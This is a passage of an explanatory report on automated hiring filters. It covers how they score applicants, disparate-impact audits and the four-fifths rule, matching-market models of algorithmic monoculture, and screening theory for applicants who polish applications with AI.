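# Automated Hiring Filters: How They Shape Who Gets Which Job, and What Bias Audits Can Show

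## How hiring filters work and how their fairness is measured

A hiring filter is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applications before a person considers them. Employers turned to filters because applying online takes very little effort, and a single opening can draw thousands of applications. Some filters simply check a list of requirements, such as a driving licence or three years in a similar job. Most modern ones contain a learned predictor, a model trained on past data that estimates how suitable an applicant is.

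Regulators and researchers usually judge a filter's fairness by comparing how often it advances applicants of different races or sexes. That comparison covers one employer's software and one pool of applicants. Who ends up in which job, and who gets none, also depends on what other employers do and which offers people accept, so a filter can pass its fairness test even in a market where every employer rejects the same people.

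### From application to offer

Suppose someone applies online for a supervisor's job at a large warehouse. The application goes into an applicant tracking system, the database in which the employer stores applications and logs what happens to them. The applicant usually first answers a few knock-out questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the country, hold a forklift licence and can work weekends. One wrong answer can disqualify them without any model being involved.

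If the answers pass, a parser breaks the résumé into fields for job titles, dates, degrees and skills. Mistakes at this step can affect the applicant's score. For example, a parser that misreads a two-column layout may drop a job, and the predictor then scores the applicant as if they had a gap in employment.

The predictor turns the fields into a score. Résumés are only one possible input. *Select Issues* (2023), a non-binding guidance document from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), also lists video-interview software that evaluates facial expressions and speech patterns, and games or tests that yield a "job fit" score. The games of one vendor, pymetrics, are unusually well documented because Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained its records for 2018 to 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure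 traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model converted their play into a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics reused the results for any further application within 330 days.

Employers can turn scores into decisions with a threshold or a ranking. With a threshold, everyone above a fixed score advances. The pymetrics convention was "recommend" above 0.5 and "do not recommend" below it, though some clients preferred three colours or five tiers. With a ranking, the recruiter works down the list until the interview slots run out, so whether an applicant advances depends on who else applied. Ranking relies more heavily on the score because it treats 0.81 as better than 0.79, while a threshold needs only a real difference between the people on either side of it. Under the US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted, evidence good enough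 to justify using a test as pass/fail may be too weak to justify ranking people by it.

In principle, a person then reviews the applications. How much that person can change depends mostly on how many there are. Positions in the pymetrics records drew 2,404 applications on average, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat those as rejections, reasoning that nobody could read so many by hand. This inference about how employers behaved is plausible, but it would be wrong where applications are fewer. In earlier work they cite, applicants ranked in the bottom half still reached the short list 18% to 31% of the time.

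Employers may also use software in the interview. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reported a survey by the testing company TestGorilla in which 21% of US organisations used generative AI for at least the initial interview. The final stage is the offer, which the applicant can decline.

### What the score predicts

A predictor estimates whatever its builders marked as success in the training data, and that is often something other than good work.

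Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The resulting score measures how closely an applicant resembles people who already hold the job. Because the random profiles did not come from workers who had failed at the job, comparing them with the employees' profiles doesn't show what separates good workers from poor ones. That information could come only from the employer's choice of which employees to use as examples. If those employees share an irrelevant habit, the model can reward it.

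Other vendors can train on past recruiter decisions, which are plentiful because every old application was either accepted or rejected. The model then predicts what the recruiters would have decided, including decisions they made out of prejudice or fatigue. A perfect model would reproduce the old process at lower cost. Performance ratings exist only for the people the employer hired, so although they seem like a better target, they don't show how the rejected applicants would have done. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

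Other filters don't use the employer's records. Some convert the résumé and the job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. The score reflects similarity of content and wording, so an applicant can raise it by paraphrasing the advertisement. In other cases, the employer gives a general language model the résumé, the job description and a prompt such as "rate this candidate from 1 to 10". The target is hard to identify here, because the model produces the sort of rating that its training on vast amounts of text makes likely, and a differently worded prompt may produce a different rating.

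A claim that a filter is "accurate" means little without knowing what it is accurate about. The OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, does not accept a test seller's assurance as evidence that a product is validated.

### How many employers use filters

Academic papers tend to repeat high estimates of how many employers use hiring algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues put the share of US employers that screen or rank applicants with algorithms at over 90%. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, put it at three-fourths, counting simple keyword filters. Most of the figures in circulation come from a survey that Harvard Business School and Accenture published in 2021.

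Newer surveys of AI use give much lower figures, though they may miss simple rule-based filters. In December 2025, SHRM, an association of human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals. Of these, 39% said their organisation used AI in HR, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR. The 27% figure overestimates the use of AI filters, because the most common recruiting uses include writing job postings and scheduling interviews as well as screening résumés.

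The US Census Bureau has the best sample. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the bureau's business survey to estimate that about 18% of firms used AI for any purpose. Roughly 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Weighted by employment, the share rises to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Human resources is one of the 15 business functions the survey covers, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The leading functions among adopters were sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). If those are the top three, at most 41% of adopters use AI in HR, or about 7% of all firms.

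That 7% and SHRM's 39% can both be right, because most firms are small, have no HR department for SHRM to survey, and hire too rarely to need a filter. People who apply to large companies meet filters far more often than a count of firms would suggest.

Surveys by companies that sell résumé services should carry less weight. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 73% of 1,000 US HR employees reported using AI in hiring decisions. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), which appears to summarize the same survey, adds that 65% reported automatic rejections before any human review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a Resume Genius survey that asked hiring managers a similar question. Only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and another 19%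 said AI screened out some candidates under rules set by humans. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the surveys.

### Limited places, several employers, one job each

A hiring filter has to reject good applicants when there are more of them than places, whereas a spam filter can let through every good message. An employer with ten interview slots and two hundred capable applicants will turn away a hundred and ninety of them, however good its software is. If a better model moves one applicant into the top ten, another drops out.

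Applicants apply to several employers but can accept only one job. Baek and colleagues model this simply. Each firm can interview a limited number of people and makes an offer to everyone who passes, and an applicant with several offers picks one at random. Suppose an applicant has probability *s* of passing, *n* firms interview that applicant, and the interviews always agree. Each firm's chance of making the hire is then *s*/*n*. If three firms interview an applicant with a 0.9 chance of passing, each has a 0.3 chance of making the hire, which is lower than the 0.4 chance a firm would have if it were the only one to interview an applicant with a 0.4 chance of passing. The value of a high score to an employer therefore depends on how many other employers interview the same applicant.

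Economists call hiring a matching market because a worker and an employer pair up only if each accepts the other. Much of the theory uses cutoffs. An employer's cutoff is the lowest score at which it will advance or hire an applicant, and competition changes it. If an employer has ten jobs to fill and everyone accepts, its cutoff is the tenth-highest score. If half of the applicants decline, the cutoff falls to about the twentieth-highest score, so about ten more people receive offers even though the software has not changed.

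Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules for people who have private information and respond to the rules. Applicants know which job they want most and how much of their résumé is polish, but employers mostly don't. If a filter rewards keywords, applicants will add them to their résumés. Designers can also change parts of the hiring process other than the score, for instance by capping the number of applications per opening or letting applicants flag a favourite employer. Baek and colleagues cite research on both measures.

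### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

US law distinguishes two ways a filter can discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, as a filter would if it subtracted points for being a woman. Disparate impact concerns a neutral rule with an unequal effect. The EEOC's example is a physical agility test that screens out a disproportionate number of women. Such a test is lawful if the employer can justify it by the needs of the job and no less discriminatory alternative is available.

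Learned predictors complicate the distinction between unequal treatment and unequal effect. Deleting the column for sex from the data removes the obvious form of unequal treatment, but the unequal effect can remain because hobbies, job titles and career breaks all correlate with sex. Adding points to one group's scores until the selection rates match would remove that effect, but it would also treat the groups unequally. The EEOC's 2023 advice pointed to an alternative. Developing a model tends to produce several versions that work about equally well, and the employer can choose one with a smaller gap between groups. An employer that considered such a version and rejected it might even be liable for doing so.

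The federal government has since turned against this part of the law. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions, as the EEOC interprets them, are unconstitutional, specifically naming the 1978 guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and other agencies could still use the guidelines. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Constangy, points out that liability for disparate impact would remain after the guidelines were rescinded. The arithmetic would also remain in use, since New York City's audit law uses it too.

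### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

The selection rate of a group is the share of its applicants whom the filter advances. If $n_g$ people from group $g$ apply and $a_g$ of them advance, then

$$s_g = \frac{a_g}{n_g}$$

The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. If 100 men and 100 women apply for the warehouse job and the filter advances 60 men and 45 women, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45. The impact ratio for women is then 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8.

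A gap can also arise by luck, and for this analysts use a two-sample test. It starts from the assumption that both groups share one underlying rate, which the pooled rate $\hat p$ estimates, and compares the observed gap with the typical size of random gaps. Writing 1 for the most selected group and 2 for the other,

$$\hat p = \frac{a_1+a_2}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad z = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

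A $z$ of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. In the example, $\hat p$ is 105/200 = 0.525, the denominator is about 0.071, and $z$ is 0.15/0.071, or roughly 2.1. The gap is large and statistically significant, which is what researchers usually mean by adverse impact. If three more women had advanced, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and $z$ about 1.7, and the filter would have passed both tests.

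The two tests often disagree. With 20 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.75 but $z$ falls below 1, so the gap could easily be noise. With 10,000 in each group and rates of 60% and 57%, the ratio passes easily at 0.95, but $z$ exceeds 4. Under the 1978 guidelines, a large gap based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact, and a gap smaller than the rule's threshold may count if it is statistically and practically significant. The guidelines also warn that the applicant pool itself may be skewed. If an employer's conduct has discouraged women from applying, the formula leaves those women out.

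The ratio also depends on how strict the filter is. A lenient filter that advances 95% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although it rejects women four times as often as men. A strict filter that advances 5% of men and 3% of women has a ratio of 0.6 and fails, although the gap is only two percentage points. An employer that moves its cutoff because rivals are taking its candidates can therefore change its impact ratio without changing the model.

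The result also depends on which stage one measures. The guidelines start from the "bottom line", the selection rate for the whole process from application to hire. If that shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine the individual stages. Suppose the warehouse's interviewers hire 12 of the 60 men who passed the filter and 12 of the 45 women. The hiring rate is then 12% of applicants in both groups, so the agencies would normally take no action over the filter's ratio of 0.75. The whole process can also fail when each stage passes, because the ratios multiply. A filter at 0.85 followed by interviews at 0.85 gives 0.72 overall.

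Even the bottom-line impact ratio covers only one employer's decisions. A woman the warehouse turned down counts the same in its ratio whether three other firms offered her a job or none did.

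## Matching theory: what happens when many employers use the same score

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers judge independently, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same score and cutoff, half are, although each employer's own records look the same in both cases.

This arithmetic explains much of the worry about shared hiring software, but it leaves out the number of jobs, which doesn't double when employers buy different software.

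When many employers rely on the same or closely related filters, researchers call the market a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In a polyculture, employers judge applicants independently. Real labour markets lie somewhere between the two. Because nobody can switch a real market from one to the other, theorists compare them in models, where they can change that one feature and hold the rest fixed.

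### Two firms and one better ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled a market in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A given candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that worth, so each hires from a ranking that contains errors. A firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or get one from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but every client receives the same list with the same errors, while the errors in one firm's own ranking are independent of those in the other's. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list, and candidates accept whatever offer they get.

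A firm hiring alone should use the better ranking. The choice is harder when two firms compete, because the firm that hires second may find its top candidate already taken. If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up. If the second firm uses a private ranking instead, it can often hire its own first choice, because independent rankings often have different candidates at the top.

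The main theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking, because the best candidate is then more likely to still be available. Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both kept their private rankings.

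The proof starts with a shared ranking as accurate as the private ones. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better with its own. As the shared ranking improves, it reaches a point where that firm is indifferent between the two. If both firms share at that point, each gets what it would get by using a private list against a rival that shares. By the second condition, that is less than each would get if both used private lists, because the shared ranking has made the rival more accurate. If the shared ranking then improves slightly more, both firms will adopt it, and both will still be worse off than if both had used private lists.

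In an example small enough to work out by hand, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm that hires them. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. That factor is 2 for private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

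| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

In either column the firm does better with the shared ranking, so both firms adopt it. Each then averages 1.239, when each would have averaged 1.241 if neither had adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to take it.

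The loss here is about 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with bell-curve errors in which it is about 4%, and one with three firms in which the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also show that the effect depends on the kind of error. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a well-known ranking formula, firms lose nothing by sharing a ranking. With 15 candidates and errors that are extreme more often than under a bell curve, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate independent one. The theorem therefore shows that a better shared tool can make hiring worse, but not that it usually does.

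In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) asked how large the loss can get with any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon Kleinberg.) Firms are in a Nash equilibrium when none can gain by switching rankings on its own. The paper compares the total value of everyone hired in the worst such equilibrium with the total when a planner assigns each firm the ranking that is best for the market as a whole. It proves that the price of anarchy, which is the planner's total divided by the equilibrium total, is at most two.

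The argument compares each firm's hire under the planner with what happens in equilibrium. In equilibrium, earlier firms take some of the people the planner would assign to later ones. If these people account for at least half of the planner's total value, the equilibrium total is at least half of the planner's. Otherwise, more than half of the planner's value is still available when the relevant firms' turns come, and those firms could expect to do at least that well by switching to the planner's choice of ranking. Since no firm in equilibrium gains by switching, those firms must already be getting at least that much.

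The second step depends on a condition called stochastic consistency. Take any two candidates and the two places they occupy in a ranking. The better candidate must be at least as likely to hold the higher place as the lower one. Bell-curve errors satisfy this, but a ranking that systematically places one group below weaker candidates doesn't. If the correct order can be as little as $1-\delta$ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises to

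$$1+\frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

which is about 2.6 for $\delta = 0.2$. Without any such condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this kind. The bound alone is weak support, because a market could still lose up to half of its potential value, and they construct an artificial example that comes arbitrarily close to that limit. The small losses in more natural examples are better evidence. The bound also assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow hires who cost more than they produce, and in that case sharing a score can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

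### Many firms and a fixed number of jobs

Applicants have little choice when there are only two firms with one vacancy each. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, built a model with many applicants and any number $m$ of firms. Each applicant has a true value $v$, and every firm prefers applicants with higher values. The firms have equal numbers of jobs, and there are fewer jobs in total than applicants. Applicants differ at random in which firm they like best, but all prefer any of the jobs to none.

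Each firm sees only an estimate, the applicant's true value $v$ plus random noise. In the monoculture, all firms see the same estimate, $v + X$. In the polyculture, each firm $f$ sees its own estimate, $v + X_f$, with independent noise. Peng and Garg assume the result is a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they have now. In their model's stable matching, each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate exceeds its cutoff, applicants take their favourite offer, and the cutoffs settle at the level that fills every job. Because the firms are alike, they all have the same cutoff.

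Whether an applicant gets a job then comes down to one comparison. In the monoculture, the applicant needs

$$v + X > P_{\text{mono}}$$

and in the polyculture the best of $m$ estimates has to clear the bar:

$$v + \max(X_1, \dots, X_m) > P_{\text{poly}}$$

When firms estimate applicants independently, each applicant has several chances to get a high estimate by luck. If the cutoff stayed where it was in the monoculture, more people would accept offers than there are jobs. The polyculture cutoff must therefore be higher, so that the number of people hired equals the number of jobs in both cases. When the number of jobs is fixed, sharing a score affects which applicants are left without a job, but not how many.

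Suppose half of the applicants have value 1 and half have value 0, the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there are jobs for half of all applicants. With a shared score the cutoff is 0.5, by symmetry. With $m$ independent scores, it is the number $P$ that solves

$$\Phi(P)^m + \Phi(P-1)^m = 1$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single noise term is below $x$. The two terms on the left are the shares of the value-0 and value-1 groups who fail at every firm.

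| How firms score applicants | Cutoff | Value-1 applicants who get a job | Value-0 applicants who get a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared score | 0.50 | 69% | 31% |
| Independent scores, 10 firms | 2.03 | 81% | 19% |
| Independent scores, 100 firms | 3.03 | 88% | 12% |

Firms in the polyculture hire better people, although none of their scores is more accurate than the monoculture's. A single noise term can easily be anywhere from −2 to 2, enough to outweigh a difference of 1 in value. The highest of 100 noise terms usually falls between 2 and 3, a range narrow enough that a difference of 1 in value usually outweighs the noise. Peng and Garg prove that, for noise like this, the people hired become almost exactly those with the highest values as the number of firms grows, while adding firms to the monoculture does not change who is hired.

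Independent scores can outperform a shared score even when each one is noisier. If their noise were twice as large as the shared score's, 10 firms would hire 67% of the value-1 applicants, and 100 firms would hire 73%.

This advantage depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a later proof by Peng and Garg that the result reverses when extreme errors are common enough. The best of many scores then mostly reflects who had the largest error, and in the limit, hiring in a polyculture becomes random. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that errors are ever independent. Recruiters share prejudices about accents and looks, and separately built algorithms use overlapping training data and the same résumés. The advantage of having many evaluators shrinks as their errors overlap more.

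They add that a shared score can also combine many judgements. In the example, if one vendor collected ten independent scores for each applicant and gave every firm the average, 94% of the value-1 applicants would get jobs, compared with 81% when ten firms use the scores separately. Hedden and Raghavan found the same order in simulations with 1,000 candidates. The shared average did best, the polyculture came fairly close, and the ordinary shared score was further behind. So the amount of independent information behind the scores can matter more than the number of algorithms. However, a vendor may not pay for ten assessments when one sells just as well, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that such pooling may not be practical.

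Applicants have a reason to like a shared score. In Peng and Garg's monoculture, anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them, so everyone who is hired works at their favourite firm. In the polyculture with ten firms, a value-1 applicant has a 15% chance of an offer from their favourite firm, a value-0 applicant has a 2% chance, and about one in six people hired would be at their first choice.

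In the monoculture, a value-1 applicant has a 69% chance of getting their favourite job and a 31% chance of getting none. In the polyculture, the same applicant has an 81% chance of getting some job, though usually not the favourite. An applicant who mainly fears unemployment would choose the polyculture. The first-choice figures depend on applicants wanting different things, because if everyone wants the same employer, few can have it. When Peng and Garg simulated markets in which applicants' tastes overlapped to varying degrees, fewer people got their first choice under either system, but in the monoculture the average hire still got a job higher on their own list.

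Applying to more firms improves an applicant's chances in the polyculture but not in the monoculture. In the ten-firm polyculture, a value-1 applicant who applies to one firm has a 15% chance of a job, while a value-0 applicant who applies to all ten has a 19% chance. Peng and Garg point out that this favours people who are able to apply widely. The monoculture removes that advantage, but applicants can tailor their materials to a single score.

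### The argument over systemic rejection

The best-known moral objection to shared filters predates these results. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) concede that an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not generally wrong that person, because an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Discrimination by race or sex is wrong for other reasons. But when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, a person whom the software misjudges can lose a large share of the available opportunities. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary criterion can't justify a harm of that size.

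In the extreme case, usually called systemic rejection, every employer a person applied to has turned them down. Creel and Hellman note that this can persist even when software satisfies the standard fairness measures, because those measures compare groups and can miss that the same individuals fail every time. They propose making decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness.

Peng and Garg's fixed-jobs result contradicts one version of this worry, that monoculture leaves more people without a job. In a simple example from Hedden and Raghavan, two firms hire one person each from three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, the runner-up at the first is the top remaining candidate at the second, so a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by the other. If every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left jobless, whether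 the firms share a ranking or use separate ones.

A different version of the objection survives, because Creel and Hellman are concerned with people whom the software misjudges. In the worked example, the shared score leaves 31% of the better applicants without a job, compared with 19% under ten independent scores. The number of jobless people is the same, but more of them are jobless because of an error. Better information in the shared score would shrink that group, as the averaging example shows, but the objection holds until an employer or vendor supplies it.

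Hedden and Raghavan also examine whether monoculture makes it more likely that a whole social group is shut out. The answer depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, a monoculture is certain to exclude a group. A polyculture may not, since 90 algorithms are less likely than one to all be biased against the same group. If no algorithm has such a bias, a monoculture can't exclude a whole group, but a polyculture still can, because the group's members can come second on every list. Which case is closer to a given labour market is an empirical question.

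A stable shared score could also leave the same people jobless every year, and someone who is out of work for ten years has a stronger complaint than someone who is out of work for one. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also reject the same person every year. Both points are fair, but the first depends on how vendors operate. With pymetrics' 330-day reuse of game results, for instance, one bad session could hurt a person's chances with several employers.

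Researchers also disagree about what counts as exclusion. In later work, Creel says applicants have had a chance only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan think human consideration is worth little unless it changes who gets the job. Their view fits a market in which employers keep lowering their cutoffs until they fill every job. It fits less well if every employer keeps the vendor's fixed threshold, such as pymetrics' 0.5. Sharing a score then increases the number of people no recruiter sees, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

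Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, concerns learning. It is the selective-labels problem across a whole market. In their simulations, people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, and each takes the option with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, nobody tries it again. Society identified the better option less reliably when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own. A shared algorithm could avoid this by selecting some candidates whose quality is uncertain, but each employer would prefer that another employer take the risk.

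### When employers interview the same people

Peng and Garg model the final stable matching but not how firms reach it. In practice, firms spend time and money on interviews, and they choose whom to interview without knowing whom their rivals are interviewing. Economists use the term "congestion" for the waste that arises when many employers pursue the same applicants or many applicants pursue the same jobs.

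Suppose two firms have one interview slot each, and there are two candidates with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Each score is the candidate's chance of passing an interview. If both firms interview the first candidate and both interviews always have the same result, the expected number of hires is 0.9. If the interviews are independent, it is 0.99, because the candidate has two chances to pass but can take only one job. If each firm interviews a different candidate, the expected number of hires is 1.7.

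Baek and colleagues extend this to $N$ firms that see the same scores and can each interview a share $c$ of all applicants, with no fixed number of hires. They compare naive firms, which all interview the highest scorers, with strategic firms, which take their rivals' choices into account. Suppose there are two firms, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $c = 0.2$, and a candidate's interview result would be the same at either firm. Naive firms both interview everyone above 0.8 and hire 18% of applicants between them. In equilibrium, strategic firms divide up everyone above 0.6 and hire 32%. Neither firm wants to interview someone the other has already chosen, because even a perfect candidate would then join it only half the time. A candidate with a score of 0.6 whom the other firm hasn't chosen is a better prospect.

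Baek and colleagues define the "price of naive selection" as the number of hires in equilibrium divided by the number under naive selection. As interview slots become very scarce, this ratio approaches $N$, because all the naive firms together hire about as many people as one firm could. If $c$ is fixed and the number of firms grows, the ratio approaches $1/c$ when interview results are independent. Strategic firms then hire up to ten times as many people as naive firms if each firm can interview a tenth of the applicants. If interviews always agree and scores are evenly spread, the limit is $1/(c(2-c))$, or about five times as many for the same $c$.

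Firms that choose strategically whom to interview need little central direction. In every case that Baek and colleagues computed, the best possible allocation of interviews produced less than 15% more hires than the equilibrium. When interview slots are scarce, firms can reach an equilibrium by choosing one after another, each responding to those before it. The resulting choices can look odd. For example, a firm may interview the top tenth of scorers and the third tenth but skip the second.

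A firm needs to know both how good an applicant is and how many rivals are interviewing the same person, but the shared score shows only how good the applicant is. Inferring the competition from its own past offers would take many interviews. Suppose that interviews from one pool of applicants lead to a hire 10% of the time and interviews from another do so 15% of the time. Baek and colleagues calculate that a firm would need 80 interviews from each pool to have an 80% chance of identifying the better one, and 254 from each for a 95% chance. Its rivals would also have to keep their behaviour constant during those interviews. Few employers could run such an experiment, so Baek and colleagues recommend that the hiring platform disclose how many firms are pursuing each applicant. A cap on applications per opening, which economists have tested on a real marketplace, also reduces congestion.

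These results limit the claim that sharing a score doesn't change the number of people hired. That claim holds if firms go back to the pool until every job is filled. Baek and colleagues allow only one round of interviews, and they say that real hiring falls somewhere between one round and a stable matching. If firms do keep going back, each naive firm may need $N$ times the interview capacity of a strategic one to make the same number of hires.

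### Why auditing filters one by one cannot settle the allocation

Two employers can each pass an audit of their selection rates perfectly and still produce unequal results together.

Suppose two employers each use a filter that passes 50% of group A and 50% of group B, so each filter's impact ratio is 1. For members of A, the two decisions are independent. Half pass the first filter, and half of those who fail it pass the second, so 75% pass at least one. For members of B, the two decisions are always identical, so the same 50% pass both filters and the other 50% pass neither. B's impact ratio for passing at least one filter is therefore 0.50/0.75, or 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

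*Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The paper is about colleges and students, but its model also covers employers. At each college, the groups have the same distribution of scores, so each college's ranking is fair by the usual standard. The groups differ only in how strongly a student's scores at different colleges are correlated. In a stable matching with too few places for everyone, members of the group with the stronger correlation are more likely to end up with no place, because a student in that group who scores low at one college is more likely to score low at the others too.

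Adding a limit on jobs to the two-employer example shows how this works. In this version, A and B are equally large, the employers have equal numbers of jobs, with enough in total for half of all applicants, and applicants take the offer they prefer. If decisions are independent for both groups, each employer passes 29% of applicants, and half of each group gets a job. If decisions are identical for B but still independent for A, fewer people pass at least one filter, so to fill their jobs the employers lower their cutoffs until each passes 38% of each group. The share of A who get a job rises to 62%, and the share of B falls to 38%.

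The chance of getting a first choice rises from 29% to 38% for both groups. Castera and colleagues also prove that two groups with the same score distribution at a college have the same chance of getting in there if it is their first choice, regardless of how their scores correlate across colleges. The disadvantage appears only after the first rejection, so an analyst who looks at one employer's pass rates will not find it.

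Counting accepted offers instead of passes would reveal a gap between the groups. In the example, each employer hires 31% of its applicants from A and 19% of those from B, even though its filter passes both groups at the same rate. The gap arises because B's successful applicants always have two offers and turn one down. The employer's own records would show only that B applicants decline more often, not that the B applicants it rejected were also rejected by the other employer.

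Separate audits can also raise a false alarm about the market as a whole. Suppose each of two employers passes 29% of A and 50% of B, with decisions again independent for A and identical for B. A's impact ratio is 0.59 at both employers, a clear failure, yet half of each group passes at least one filter. The employers may still owe A an explanation, since its members are less likely to get the job they most want. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025) gives formulas for how well a disadvantaged group is represented among those selected by two institutions, based on how far the institutions undervalue the group and how closely their evaluations agree.

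The theorem on correlation requires cutoffs to fall as correlation rises. Castera and colleagues prove that they do for two colleges and, under symmetry assumptions, for more, but rely on simulations for other cases. Their figures on how correlation can come to differ between groups are from schools. In Chile, 21.3% of disadvantaged students had priority at a sibling's school in 2023, compared with 15.6% of other students. Priority at a single school makes a student's rankings at different schools less alike. In hiring, correlation could also differ between groups if a shared algorithm's data were more informative about one group than another, but the size of the difference would have to be measured.

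Measuring it requires records that follow the same applicant across employers. An employer rarely has such records, but a vendor with many clients does. Bommasani and colleagues used records from the vendor pymetrics to study how sharing a vendor links applicants' outcomes at different employers.

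## Screening theory: choosing a rule when applicants can polish their applications

The matching models treat an applicant's score as a possibly noisy measurement that the applicant can't change. But applicants rewrite their cover letters, practice for tests and ask language models for help. Economists who study screening ask which rule an employer should choose if it expects applicants to do this.

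### When an application reveals ability

Employers can't observe ability before they hire, so they look at things applicants have acquired or produced, such as degrees and work samples. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that these reveal ability only if they are easier for able people to obtain or produce than for less able people.

Suppose a software firm asks applicants for a sample project, and each applicant would do up to ten hours of unpaid work to get the job. A capable applicant needs six hours for the project and a weak one needs fifteen, so only the capable ones submit. If a new tool halves both times, everyone submits, but the firm can restore the old outcome by making the project twice as long. If the tool instead cuts both times to one hour, a longer project doesn't help, because it takes both applicants equally long. The employer needs a project that takes weak applicants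 longer than capable ones, and applications can become much quicker to produce without removing that difference.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model applicants who can improve their output through creative work, where expertise helps, or through routine work, where AI helps everyone equally. Once AI is good enough, everyone in the model relies on routine work and the output no longer reveals ability. They advise setting tasks with a large creative part. In nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but a similar number of routine ones. Those contests took place before ChatGPT, so they can't show which tasks still need human creativity.

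### When applicants differ in how well they polish

AI may also help some applicants more than others. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies an employer that can hire only a fixed share of its applicants. The employer sees each applicant's observable quality $z$, which summarizes their credentials and work history. It can't see their latent quality $x$, which covers whatever else makes them good at the job, or their manipulation ability $\theta$, which is skill at making an application look good and has no value in the job.

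Applicants submit a report $r$ about their latent quality. This stands for anything they produce for the employer, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. A report at or below the truth is free, and inflating it costs

$$c\left(\frac{(r-x)_+}{\theta}\right)$$

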